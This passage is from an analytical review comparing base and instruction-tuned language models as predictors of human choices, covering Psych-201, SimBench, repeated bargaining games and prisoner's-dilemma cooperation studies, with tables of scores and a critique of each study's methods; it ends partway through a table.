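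It made almost no difference in either base or tuned models. The effect ranged from a d of −0.02, a slight harm, to 0.02, a slight benefit. This was true even in experiments on development, where children and adults are known to behave differently.

The transcripts may make persona prompts less useful in this test than in an ordinary simulation. By the fiftieth trial, the model has 49 of the participant's choices, which probably reveal more about how she gambles than her age does. A model simulating a shopper with no history has only the persona prompt. The finding also concerns individuals, and a persona prompt could still improve a group's answers on average, as some earlier studies found.

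### SimBench: predicting how a group divides

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. Each question is multiple choice and stands alone. The model predicts what share of a group chose each option. For most questions the group is everyone in the dataset, for example American crowdworkers. A second set of questions asks about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

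The error measure is total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ is the share of people who chose option k and qₖ is the model's prediction. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The SimBench score compares this error with that of U, an even guess that gives every option the same share:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

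A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and anything worse than an even guess is negative. (The published scores divide by the average TVD(P, U) for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want a new car park, 30% don't and 10% have no opinion. A guess that assigns a third of residents to each answer has a TVD of 0.267.

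| Prediction | Yes / no / no opinion | TVD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0.300 | −12.5 |
| Cautious model | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.100 | 62.5 |
| Even guess | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.267 | 0 |

The confident model correctly identifies the most popular answer but scores worse than a guess made with no knowledge of the town, because the score also depends on how well the model predicts the less popular answers.

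Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored highest at 40.80, meaning its predictions removed about 40% of the error of an even guess. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Reasoning at length before answering made little difference. Claude's score fell to 39.46, while OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort.

The full results include 13 base-tuned pairs.

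| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.53 | 18.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.66 | 18.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.65 | −1.91 |
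| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Above 10 billion, the tuned model wins in seven of eight pairs, with OLMo-2-13B as the exception. Below 10 billion, the base model wins in every pair.

### Consensus and disagreement

The benefit of tuning depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. They grouped the questions by entropy and averaged the gain from tuning in each group over 13 pairs of base and tuned models. On questions with strong consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and was negative for the most divisive questions. The car park question, with its 60/30/10 split, has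 an entropy of 0.82, so tuning would probably make little difference there.

The correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.942 across averages over bins, which smooth out most of the variation between questions. It therefore doesn't show how closely disagreement tracks the result for a single question. In a separate regression on individual questions, disagreement, the dataset and the model together explained only about 17% of the variation in error.

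Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the mode-seeking objective of preference training, an explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. Part of the pattern may arise because an even guess automatically becomes more accurate as people divide more evenly. Some of the base models, such as Llama-3.1-70B with a score of 1.21, did little better than an even guess. A base model can therefore win on divisive questions because its predictions are vague, even if it cannot predict who disagrees or why.

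A mediation analysis tried to separate the good and bad effects of tuning. This method splits the effect of a cause into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable was the entropy of the model's own predictions, and the calculation had two steps:

- Tuning lowered the entropy of predictions by 0.11, after allowing for the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed.
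- Each full unit of entropy was worth 15.60 points of score, so the lost entropy cost 1.74 points (the product of the unrounded figures).

Tuning was also associated with a direct gain of 6.46 points, which leaves a net gain of 4.72 after this loss. Hu and colleagues think the direct gain probably comes from better instruction-following and a better grasp of the persona.

That interpretation is uncertain because the team got predictions from base and tuned models in different ways. They used the probabilities of the answer letters for a base model, but asked a tuned model to write what percentage of the group would choose each option. The 6.46 points therefore include any benefit from asking for percentages as well as the benefit of the training.

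### Disapproved traits and narrower groups

Even the best models did very badly on some subjects. Hu and colleagues report that scores were often worse than a uniform guess on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the belief that manipulation works and matters more than morality. One item is about whether people agree that you should never tell anyone your real reason for doing something unless it is useful to do so. The models also did very badly at predicting belief in conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government knowingly helped the attacks of 11 September 2001, and how funny people find jokes.

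The team links these failures to training that discourages models from expressing such views. This fits the idea of a normative bias, but the results come from five tuned models, with no base models for comparison. A negative score also doesn't show whether a model predicted too few Machiavellians or too many. The Machiavellianism answers come from volunteers on a personality-test website, who may be unusual. And GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so a tuned model can sometimes predict answers about an unpopular attitude.

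The models also did worse on narrower groups than on the general population for the same questions. Their scores fell by an average of 9.91 points when the group was specified by religiosity, 4.97 by politics, and 1.24 by gender. These drops are probably upper limits, because the team picked questions on which groups differ most. Together with the persona result from Psych-201, they suggest that describing someone to a model is a weak way to get that person's answers.

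### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because the Qwen2.5 family appears in both benchmarks. In Psych-201, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models were slightly worse than their base models, with an average d of 0.04. In SimBench, tuning more than doubled the score of Qwen2.5-72B. Three differences between the tests could be responsible for the conflict.

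#### How the researchers obtained the answers

Psych-201 uses the probabilities that a model assigns to responses, for both base and tuned models. SimBench does this only for base models and has tuned models write out percentages. Hu and colleagues also tried using probabilities with several tuned models, and every one did far worse than when it wrote out percentages. Many scored far below zero, while the base models did reasonably well. If SimBench used probabilities for both kinds of model, its results would look much more like those of Psych-201.

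Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They put 59 questions about the economy, from a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to three base-tuned pairs in two ways. In "emulation", the model answered an interviewer many times, each time in its own words as one participant, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. In "estimation", the model predicted the percentage of people giving each answer. The figures below are TVDs from the real survey, averaged over the general population and six groups. Lower is better, and an even guess has a TVD of 0.271.

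| Model | Emulation: base | Emulation: tuned | Estimation: base | Estimation: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |

The base models were better at emulation in every comparison, but the two larger tuned models were better at estimation. The smallest pair was nearly level at estimation, which fits the weak results of small tuned models in SimBench. The questions and the population were the same throughout, so changing the task is enough to reverse which kind of model does better. The tuned models' advantage in SimBench is also unlikely to be only an artefact, because both kinds of model wrote out percentages here and the larger tuned ones still did better.

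The base models emulated people better than the tuned models did, but their success was modest. By this measure they beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons, though they beat it in 20 of 21 by a measure that penalises near misses less than answers at the wrong end of the scale. They also understated the differences between groups, at about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. Simulated Republicans and Democrats from a tuned model would thus tend to be further apart than real ones, even though the answers within each group varied too little.

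*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found the same split in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers put each of 100 opinion questions to 100 personas, and the TVD between the pooled answers and Pew's results was 0.46. When the model estimated the percentages directly, the TVD was 0.22. In a further check, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 repeated calls.

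The paper also tested an OLMo-2 model at successive stages of training on drawing answers at random in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. The average TVD from the target rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training with DPO, and 0.442 after training on problems with checkable answers. SimBench includes OLMo-2 models from several of the same stages, and there preference training improved the scores of the larger models, from 11.28 to 19.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from −20.54 to 9.42 for the 13-billion one. The 7-billion model got worse. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the same kind of training seems able to improve a model's estimates while damaging its ability to answer like a varied group of people.

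SimBench scores closely follow scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.94, though across only eight models. This is a further sign that SimBench mainly tests knowledge about people.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared emulation and estimation on nine tasks. General-purpose models' estimates were usually more accurate than their pooled answers, but models that did well at one method tended to do well at the other. The clearest exception was Centaur, a model further trained on records of psychology experiments, which came second when it answered as individuals and last when it estimated. So the method of asking matters most in comparisons between models with different kinds of training, such as base and tuned models.

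#### Individuals or groups

Psych-201 scores predictions of individual people, and SimBench scores predictions of groups. This difference matters less than it seems, because when many people answer one question and the model knows nothing about any of them, the average NLL depends only on how the group divides. For the car park, the average loss would be 0.94 for the cautious model, 1.10 for the even guess and 1.21 for the confident model, which is the same ranking as in SimBench.

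The difference between individuals and groups therefore can't by itself favour base models in such a case. It starts to matter when the model has usable information about a particular person. Grief-Albert and colleagues also used group targets throughout, and the best-performing model still changed with the task, so the conflict can arise without a switch from groups to individuals. Such a switch could still add to the conflict, since no study has varied only the target.

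#### Transcripts or single questions

In Psych-201, most of the useful information about a person is in the transcript. A participant who has picked the risky gamble eight times out of ten will probably pick it again, and a base model has been trained extensively to continue long documents the way they began. Post-training may weaken this tendency, because an assistant should give a good answer even if its previous ones were bad. If so, long transcripts would increase the base models' advantage.

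SimBench's format probably puts base models at a disadvantage. Its prompts tell the model that it is a group of people with certain characteristics and instruct it to reply only with one of the options. Unlike base models, tuned models have learned to follow such instructions. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave their base models a more natural prompt, written as a dialogue between an interviewer and a participant. Those models were better at emulation than tuned models even with single questions, so base models don't need long transcripts to outperform tuned ones.

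Nobody has yet measured how much the transcripts contribute to the gap between base and tuned models. The data already exist, because every Psych-201 session starts with a response for which the model has no earlier choices to go on. The transcripts are responsible for part of the gap if it is narrow at the start of a session and grows with each trial, but not if it is as wide on the first trial as on the hundredth.

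The method of obtaining answers is by far the best supported of the three explanations. A researcher who wants to forecast a poll therefore has good reason to ask a large tuned model for percentages. But one who wants simulated people to bargain, argue or complain needs a model that can produce the behaviour itself, and a high SimBench score is weak evidence of that. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, as it found that tuned models' free-text replies were longer and less varied than people's replies to the same prompts.

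Outside researchers don't know whether the split persists in the strongest commercial models, because the developers don't release the base versions. Grief-Albert and colleagues found the lowest estimation error, a TVD of 0.142, in Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, but they didn't test it on emulation.

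## Bargaining and other repeated games

Psych-201 leaves open how much of the base models' advantage depends on the long transcripts in its prompts. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart compared predictions for early and late moves in repeated games. They used 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other games. Base models predicted better in most comparisons, but their lead came from later rounds. Tuned models more often predicted better on first moves and in games with only one move. The researchers attribute this pattern to a normative bias in tuned models, though they have weaker evidence for this explanation than for the pattern itself.

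### What the players decided

Three of the four kinds of game come from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024). A person played one role through a website, and a language model played the other.

In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob divide between $100 and $1 million. They take turns proposing a split, sometimes with a written message, and the other player accepts or rejects it. In most versions the money loses value each round, which the researchers described to participants as inflation. If the players never agree, both get nothing. The models had to predict whether the person would accept each offer.

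Game theory has an exact solution for this game when both players know the rates of loss and there is no final round. If δA and δB are the fractions of value that the money keeps each round for Alice and for Bob, Alice should propose to keep

(1 − δB) / (1 − δA·δB)

of the money, and Bob should accept at once. Suppose the money keeps 95% of its value for Alice but only 80% for Bob. Alice then keeps 83% and Bob gets 17%. If Bob refuses, the most he can get Alice to accept next round is a 21% share for himself, which will be worth only 17% to him by then. Many people would presumably turn down 17% anyway because they resent it.

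People's choices in the bargaining game also seemed to depend on the first offer they received. When a model made the first offer to a person, the correlation between that offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63, compared with 0.18 when a person made the first offer to a model. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people were anchored, meaning they judged later offers against the first number they saw. Part of the difference may arise simply because a first offer that the other player accepts is also the final outcome.

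The persuasion game lasts 20 rounds. In each round a seller learns whether a product is good or bad and sends a message to the buyer, who decides whether to pay a fixed price. The seller earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, so in a single round the buyer has no reason to believe the message. Over many rounds the seller can gain or lose a reputation for honesty. The models had to predict the choices of human buyers.

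In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item. The person can accept the current price, reject it and continue, or give up and trade with an outsider called John for no gain. The researchers counted rejecting and giving up as the same answer.

The fourth kind consists of two games in which both players choose between two options at the same time. For *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's models play both games, and the published version added 195 people, who played ten rounds of each. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can cooperate or defect. In an invented example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, but two defectors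 end up worse off than two cooperators. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. They gain nothing by going separately, and people who play repeatedly often alternate between the two events.

### From token probabilities to a score

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. The prompt ended just before the word that recorded the decision, and they recorded the model's probabilities for the next word. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60.

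The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and what people did, with accepting coded as 1 and refusing as 0. In the other games, buying or cooperating also counts as 1. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and choices match perfectly, apart from scale, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A negative correlation means the model tends to give higher chances of acceptance to offers that people refused.

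Correlation does not measure the overall level of the predictions. Suppose two people accept and two refuse. One model gives them chances of acceptance of 60%, 55%, 45% and 40%, and another gives 95%, 90%, 80% and 75%. Both models' predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the actual decisions, although the second model predicts that nearly everybody will accept. A tuned model's score would therefore not fall if it overstated everyone's willingness to accept by the same amount. It scores badly only if it is poor at distinguishing acceptances from refusals.

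The researchers dropped a pair from a game if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers. They also dropped pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
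| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

Base models won 91% of these comparisons, a ratio of nearly ten to one. Without either filter they won 380 of 480, or 79%, so the filters affect the size of the base models' lead but not its direction. Filtering matters most for persuasion, where keeping the pairs that predicted people poorly shrinks the lead from 32–4 to 35–17.

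Some differences were large. In bargaining, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's choices and the tuned version had −0.27. The tuned model therefore tended to rate offers as more likely to be accepted when people had refused them. Even the winning base models were far from accurate. Their correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation in people's choices.

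The paper's significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat every comparison as independent. But 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models, and all pairs in a game predict the same human decisions. The consistency of the result across developers is more convincing than the p-values. Base models were ahead in each of the seven families with the most comparisons, from 5–3 for SmolLM to 17–0 for Llama.

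### Prompts, personas and model size

Base models won the main comparison by 9.7 to 1. In that comparison they received plain text, while tuned models received the same text with their usual chat markers. When the researchers gave both kinds of model the same format, base models won by 5.0 to 1 on plain text and by 5.3 to 1 with chat markers. The difference in format may therefore explain some of the original gap, but base models kept a clear lead without it.

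Changing the instructions made almost no difference. Across the ten prompt versions that produced enough usable answers in bargaining and negotiation, base models beat tuned models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Base models won 100–6 when the prompt told the model to maximise its own gain, 102–4 when it called for gut feeling, and 105–3 when it asked the model to predict what a participant had decided. If the tuned models' only problem were that they played a kind person by default, telling them to maximise their own gain should have helped them more.

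All these versions took the prediction from token probabilities. In SimBench, tuned models did far worse with this method than when they wrote out percentages, so a tuned model might forecast the games better if it could state a number. That would not make it a better simulated player, however, because a player has to make a choice.

The gap between base and tuned models was wider among larger models. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for pairs with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games, it rose from 0.04 to 0.11. In SimBench, by contrast, tuned models overtook base models as model size increased.

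### First moves and single decisions

The researchers then scored first-round decisions separately from later ones. Each cell gives base wins followed by tuned wins.

| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |

The tuned models' lead in round one is statistically significant only in bargaining. In two of the other games it could easily be chance, so it is safer to call the two kinds of model about level there. In the prisoner's dilemma, tuned models led 20–12 over the first three rounds, which could also be chance, and then lost 93–23 over the next four. The large change after the opening is more reliable and appears in all four games.

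The change is partly due to who is still playing. Bargaining and negotiation games continue past round one only if a player refuses an offer, so later rounds have more stubborn players and worse offers. But the persuasion game always lasts 20 rounds, and base models gained there too.

If base models win because they make better use of a player's history, they should lose their advantage in games without one. The researchers tested this on 2,416 one-shot games, each with two players and two options, using about 93,000 human decisions. The models had to predict what share of people chose each option. Tuned models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14, with tuned models ahead in all 12 types of game.

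However, this result is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists each model's correlation with people's choices in the one-shot games. Every value is between −0.13 and 0.16. If these figures are right, neither kind of model predicted people at all well, and no pair would have passed the usual filter of 0.3, yet the paper reports 71 valid pairs. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 57–14 count is weak support for any theory.

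The second test used 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Tuned models beat base models 62–28, and many models predicted people's choices well, with correlations above 0.7. But among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model was ahead in 12. Tuning raised the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B from 0.57 to 0.77 but lowered it for Qwen2-72B from 0.81 to 0.72. Tuning may mostly help models whose base versions have trouble with this kind of question.

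### The argument for a normative bias

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart expect the exponential tilt to favour cooperative, fair and socially appropriate conduct because raters prefer it. In a long game, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. Raters would not endorse much of this, so a tuned model gives it too little probability. In a single decision, people have nobody to punish and no reputation to protect, and their behaviour is closer to textbook recommendations, so the same bias does no harm and may even help.

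To check the last step, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a pair of strategies, possibly involving chance, from which neither player can gain by switching alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, against 0.28 for the base models, and the tuned model was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 model pairs.

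The researchers also use the tuned models' wins on lotteries and one-shot games to argue against a simpler explanation, that post-training makes models forget things and so become worse in general. If that were true, the tuned models would lose on these tasks too. This is a good argument, and the lotteries support it even without the doubtful one-shot count.

It is not a good argument against the loss of one particular ability. Post-training may weaken a model's habit of continuing a record the way it began, which is also a possible cause of the Psych-201 result. Tuned models would then do fine on first moves and single decisions but fall behind as the history grows, as they do in the data. This explanation does not depend on norms. The paper leaves open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

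Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by looking at participants who followed the textbook strategy for all ten rounds. Tuned models should predict these players especially well if they have a normative bias, but should still predict them less accurately than base models do if the problem is poor use of earlier rounds.

### Approved conduct and textbook rationality

"Normative" has two meanings in this argument. It can refer to conduct that people approve of, such as sharing fairly or keeping a promise, or to the choice that game theory calls rational for a player who cares only about his own payoff. The account of what raters reward uses the first meaning, but the comparison with Nash equilibrium measures how closely behaviour fits the second.

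In a prisoner's dilemma, these norms lead to opposite choices. Most people would approve of cooperating, but the textbook answer is to defect, even over ten rounds, if both players know when the game will end. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both should defect. Both know this in round nine, so cooperating then cannot secure cooperation in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A bias toward approved conduct would make a model overpredict how much people cooperate, while a bias toward the textbook answer would make it underpredict.

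*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* quotes GPT-4's reasoning in a one-off dilemma between friends. GPT-4 argued that a single choice would show how much trust there was in the friendship and recommended cooperating, whereas game theory treats a game that will never be repeated as a safe occasion to defect.

In bargaining, it is hard to say which behaviour raters would approve of. If Alice offers Bob 17%, he should accept under textbook game theory. A rater who likes agreeable people might also want him to accept, while one who cares about fairness might want him to refuse. Unless researchers specify the norm in advance, almost any error by a tuned model can count as normative bias.

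Both biases could exist in the same model because post-training has several parts. Raters who judge conversations may reward kindness, while training on mathematics problems rewards the correct answer. A one-shot game presented as a table of payoffs closely resembles a mathematics problem. This explanation is speculation, and the study can't test it because it compares only base models with finished tuned ones. The correlations also can't show whether a tuned model predicts too much or too little cooperation, because they ignore the overall level. A simple check would be to compare, for each round, the average chance of cooperation that each model predicts with the share of people who cooperated.

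At most, the evidence shows that post-training makes models' token probabilities worse at distinguishing people's choices once a game has a history, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. It is still unclear whether the cause is approval, textbook reasoning or weaker use of the history.

### Machine opponents and simulated players

All the human participants played against language models or strategies taken from them, so the results could be different for games between people. In the matrix games, they knew that the other player might be a model. In the GLEE games, they saw only a name such as Alice and did not know that the other player was a model. This may have kept their attitudes natural, but it did not make the model behave like a person. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, whose moves supplied the strategies for the matrix games, never cooperated again after a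 single defection unless the prompt mentioned that players can make mistakes. People facing such an opponent may give up on cooperation sooner than they would with a person who might forgive them.

All 120 pairs are open-weight models, the largest with about 72 billion parameters. As in Psych-201 and SimBench, the comparison of base and tuned models leaves out the largest commercial models. The gap between base and tuned models is wider among larger models, which gives some reason to expect a gap in the largest commercial models too, but commercial developers also use different post-training.

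Predicting a person's next move is also easier than simulating a player through a whole game. Before each prediction, the model saw what the real person had done up to that point, so a wrong prediction in round three did not affect round four. In a simulation, the model's own moves become part of the game's history. If it defects by mistake in round three, the opponent may retaliate, and the rest of the game may be very unlike one a person would have played. The overall level of the predictions also matters in a simulation, because a base model could rank offers just as people do and still accept 85% of them when people accept half.

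GLEE compares how people and models play, and the differences are large. After adjusting for the rules and the opponent, Shapira and colleagues found that people earned more than all 13 models in the persuasion games and less than all of them in negotiation. In bargaining, people did better than every model when they made the first offer and worse than every model when they received it. But all the models were tuned, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from post-training.

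## Excess cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The scores in the study by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart don't show whether a model expects too much cooperation or too little. Other researchers have had models play the prisoner's dilemma and counted how often they cooperate. Several found that models cooperate more than people do, and preference training became the usual explanation. However, measurements inside one base model and its tuned version suggest that tuning made that model less cooperative.

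### Cooperation rates of models and people

The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example: 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. Alice earns more by defecting, whatever Bob does. But suppose she also cares about Bob's points, and gives them a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w. If Bob cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5(1 − w), so she prefers to cooperate when w is above 0.4. If Bob defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1, so she prefers to cooperate when w is above 0.2.

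Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, estimated how much weight chatbots give to the other player's payoff. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, had 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six games, 30 times in each role. It compared their choices with those of more than 88,000 people, mostly students, on a teaching platform. The chatbots' choices best fitted a player who cares equally about both sides' payoffs (w = 0.5). With the payoffs above, such a player always cooperates. In the first round of a five-round prisoner's dilemma, the two chatbots cooperated in 77% and 92% of sessions, compared with 45% for people. The chatbots also never kept all the money in sharing games, as many people did.

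Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, found a similar gap. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments.

The size of the excess depends on which people the models are compared with. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, took their human data from an earlier 100-round experiment in which people cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner, but only 28.5% of the time when their partners changed. A model that cooperated in half the rounds would be more cooperative than the people whose partners changed, but less cooperative than those who kept the same partner.

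### Forgiveness

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested whether models also forgive more. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, α, so the model's choices could not influence them. With the payoffs above, defecting earns an average of 1 + 4α points a round and cooperating earns 3α, so defecting is always better.

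GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with opponents that defected more than half the time. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with very hostile opponents, but it switched to cooperating nearly always when opponents defected less than about 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent never defected. Fontana and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more cooperative than people and that Llama 3 was closer to them. They based this comparison on earlier studies of people and did not test people against the same opponents.

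GPT-4 was much less forgiving than this in the games that Akata and colleagues ran.

Apparent forgiveness may also be a failure to keep track of the game. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 soon learned to defect when its prompt showed only the last ten rounds. When the prompt showed the whole game, it drifted back towards cooperation and cooperated in every round after about round 50. Fontana and colleagues suggest that this happened because Llama 2 tends to choose positive options and has trouble using long prompts. Trouble with long prompts would fit the suspicion that tuned models predict late moves badly because they make poor use of a game's history.

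*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports that researchers usually attribute excess cooperation to post-training for helpfulness. The exponential tilt would produce this excess if raters liked cooperative replies. But the studies by Mei, Brookins, Fontana and their colleagues tested only tuned models, so they show an excess but not its cause. Llama 3 was also post-trained, yet it was not generous.

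### Complete cooperation in self-play

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the usual explanation in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four tuned open models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves, with the payoffs above. In the prompt, they instructed each model to maximise its own total, named the game, and stated that both players defect in the Nash equilibrium.

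Under direct prompting, each model had to answer with one word. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of all ten runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smallest model, cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

The larger models did not cooperate unconditionally. When any of them played against the 8B model, both players ended up defecting almost all the time. Llama-3-70B is also the model that rarely cooperated in Fontana and colleagues' experiment, where its play most resembled "grim trigger", a strategy that cooperates until the opponent first defects and never again. The two results are compatible because the model cooperates with an opponent that never defects, and a copy of itself is such an opponent. Games between copies alone would therefore make the model seem far more forgiving than it is.

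Cooperating with a reliable partner is also a sensible way to earn points. Over 50 rounds, two cooperators earn 150 points each and two defectors earn 50 each. The prompt specifies "many rounds" but not how many, so the players cannot reason backwards from a known last round. The models' cooperation is therefore not necessarily a mistake, even by textbook standards. It would still be a poor simulation of people, who cooperated only 56% of the time with a fixed partner in the experiment Gao and Raffo cite.

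### A late surge inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then examined how the models make their choices. A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, 32 in the 8B model. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, and after the last layer the model converts the list into probabilities for the next word. A method called the logit lens applies this conversion after each earlier layer, which roughly shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

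The prompts for this test described games in which both players had defected in every round so far. In the tuned 8B model, the first 24 layers favoured defecting. Cooperation's share of the combined probability of the two options then rose to 95% at the second-last layer and fell to 39% at the last. Llama-3-70B had a similar late rise, to 97%, but ended at 82%. Qwen2.5-72B also reached 97% and ended at 59%.

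The paper claims that the size of the final correction matches how these three models play when they reason step by step, but its own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B has the highest final reading but defects almost every time when it reasons step by step. The mistake seems to come from reading a score of 0.00 as full cooperation when it means full defection. The readings fit the one-word answers somewhat better, since the 8B model has the lowest reading and is the only one that defects when answering in one word.

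A second experiment tested whether the internal activity affects the choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in the 8B model's activity that separated two kinds of prompt, and they set its strength by hand at one layer. As they increased it, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 93%, and the model's text stayed fluent. This direction can therefore control the choice, at least in one model. However, when they repeated the search on new prompts, they found a different direction that had little effect when set the same way, so it is unclear what the original direction represents.

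The most important result on the role of training comes from an appendix that compares the 8B model with its base version. In the base model, the probability of cooperating passed 60% by layer 13, peaked near 99% and stayed high to the end. In the tuned model, the last layer brought the probability back down. If these readings reflect how the models would play, pretraining produced the tendency to cooperate in this pair and tuning reduced it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the base model learned the tendency from human writing, which they describe as mostly cooperative in tone, but they didn't test this.

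This comparison has serious limits:

- It covers one base-tuned pair and one game. The tuned 8B model is also the one that doesn't cooperate too much. The paper has no base version of the three models that do, so tuning could have restrained cooperation in the small model and increased it in the large ones.
- The prompts for the internal measurements left out the usual chat markers. This puts the tuned model in an unfamiliar format but not the base model, and some of the difference between them could come from that.
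- The readings compare only the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the samples that the paper prints, the tuned 8B model was about to write something else at that point, a request to respond with an answer.
- The base model's readings come from an older procedure that drew its prompts at random. For the tuned model, that procedure gave a peak of about 80%, where the newer one gives 95%.

The appendix also doesn't report the base model playing any games. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that excess cooperation must come from tuning. It is compatible with the base models' better predictions of people's moves in repeated games, because those scores don't measure the overall level of cooperation.

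### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

The larger models' complete cooperation depended on the names of the two options. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt in stages and recorded how often the first player cooperated under direct prompting.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not mentioned | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
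| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
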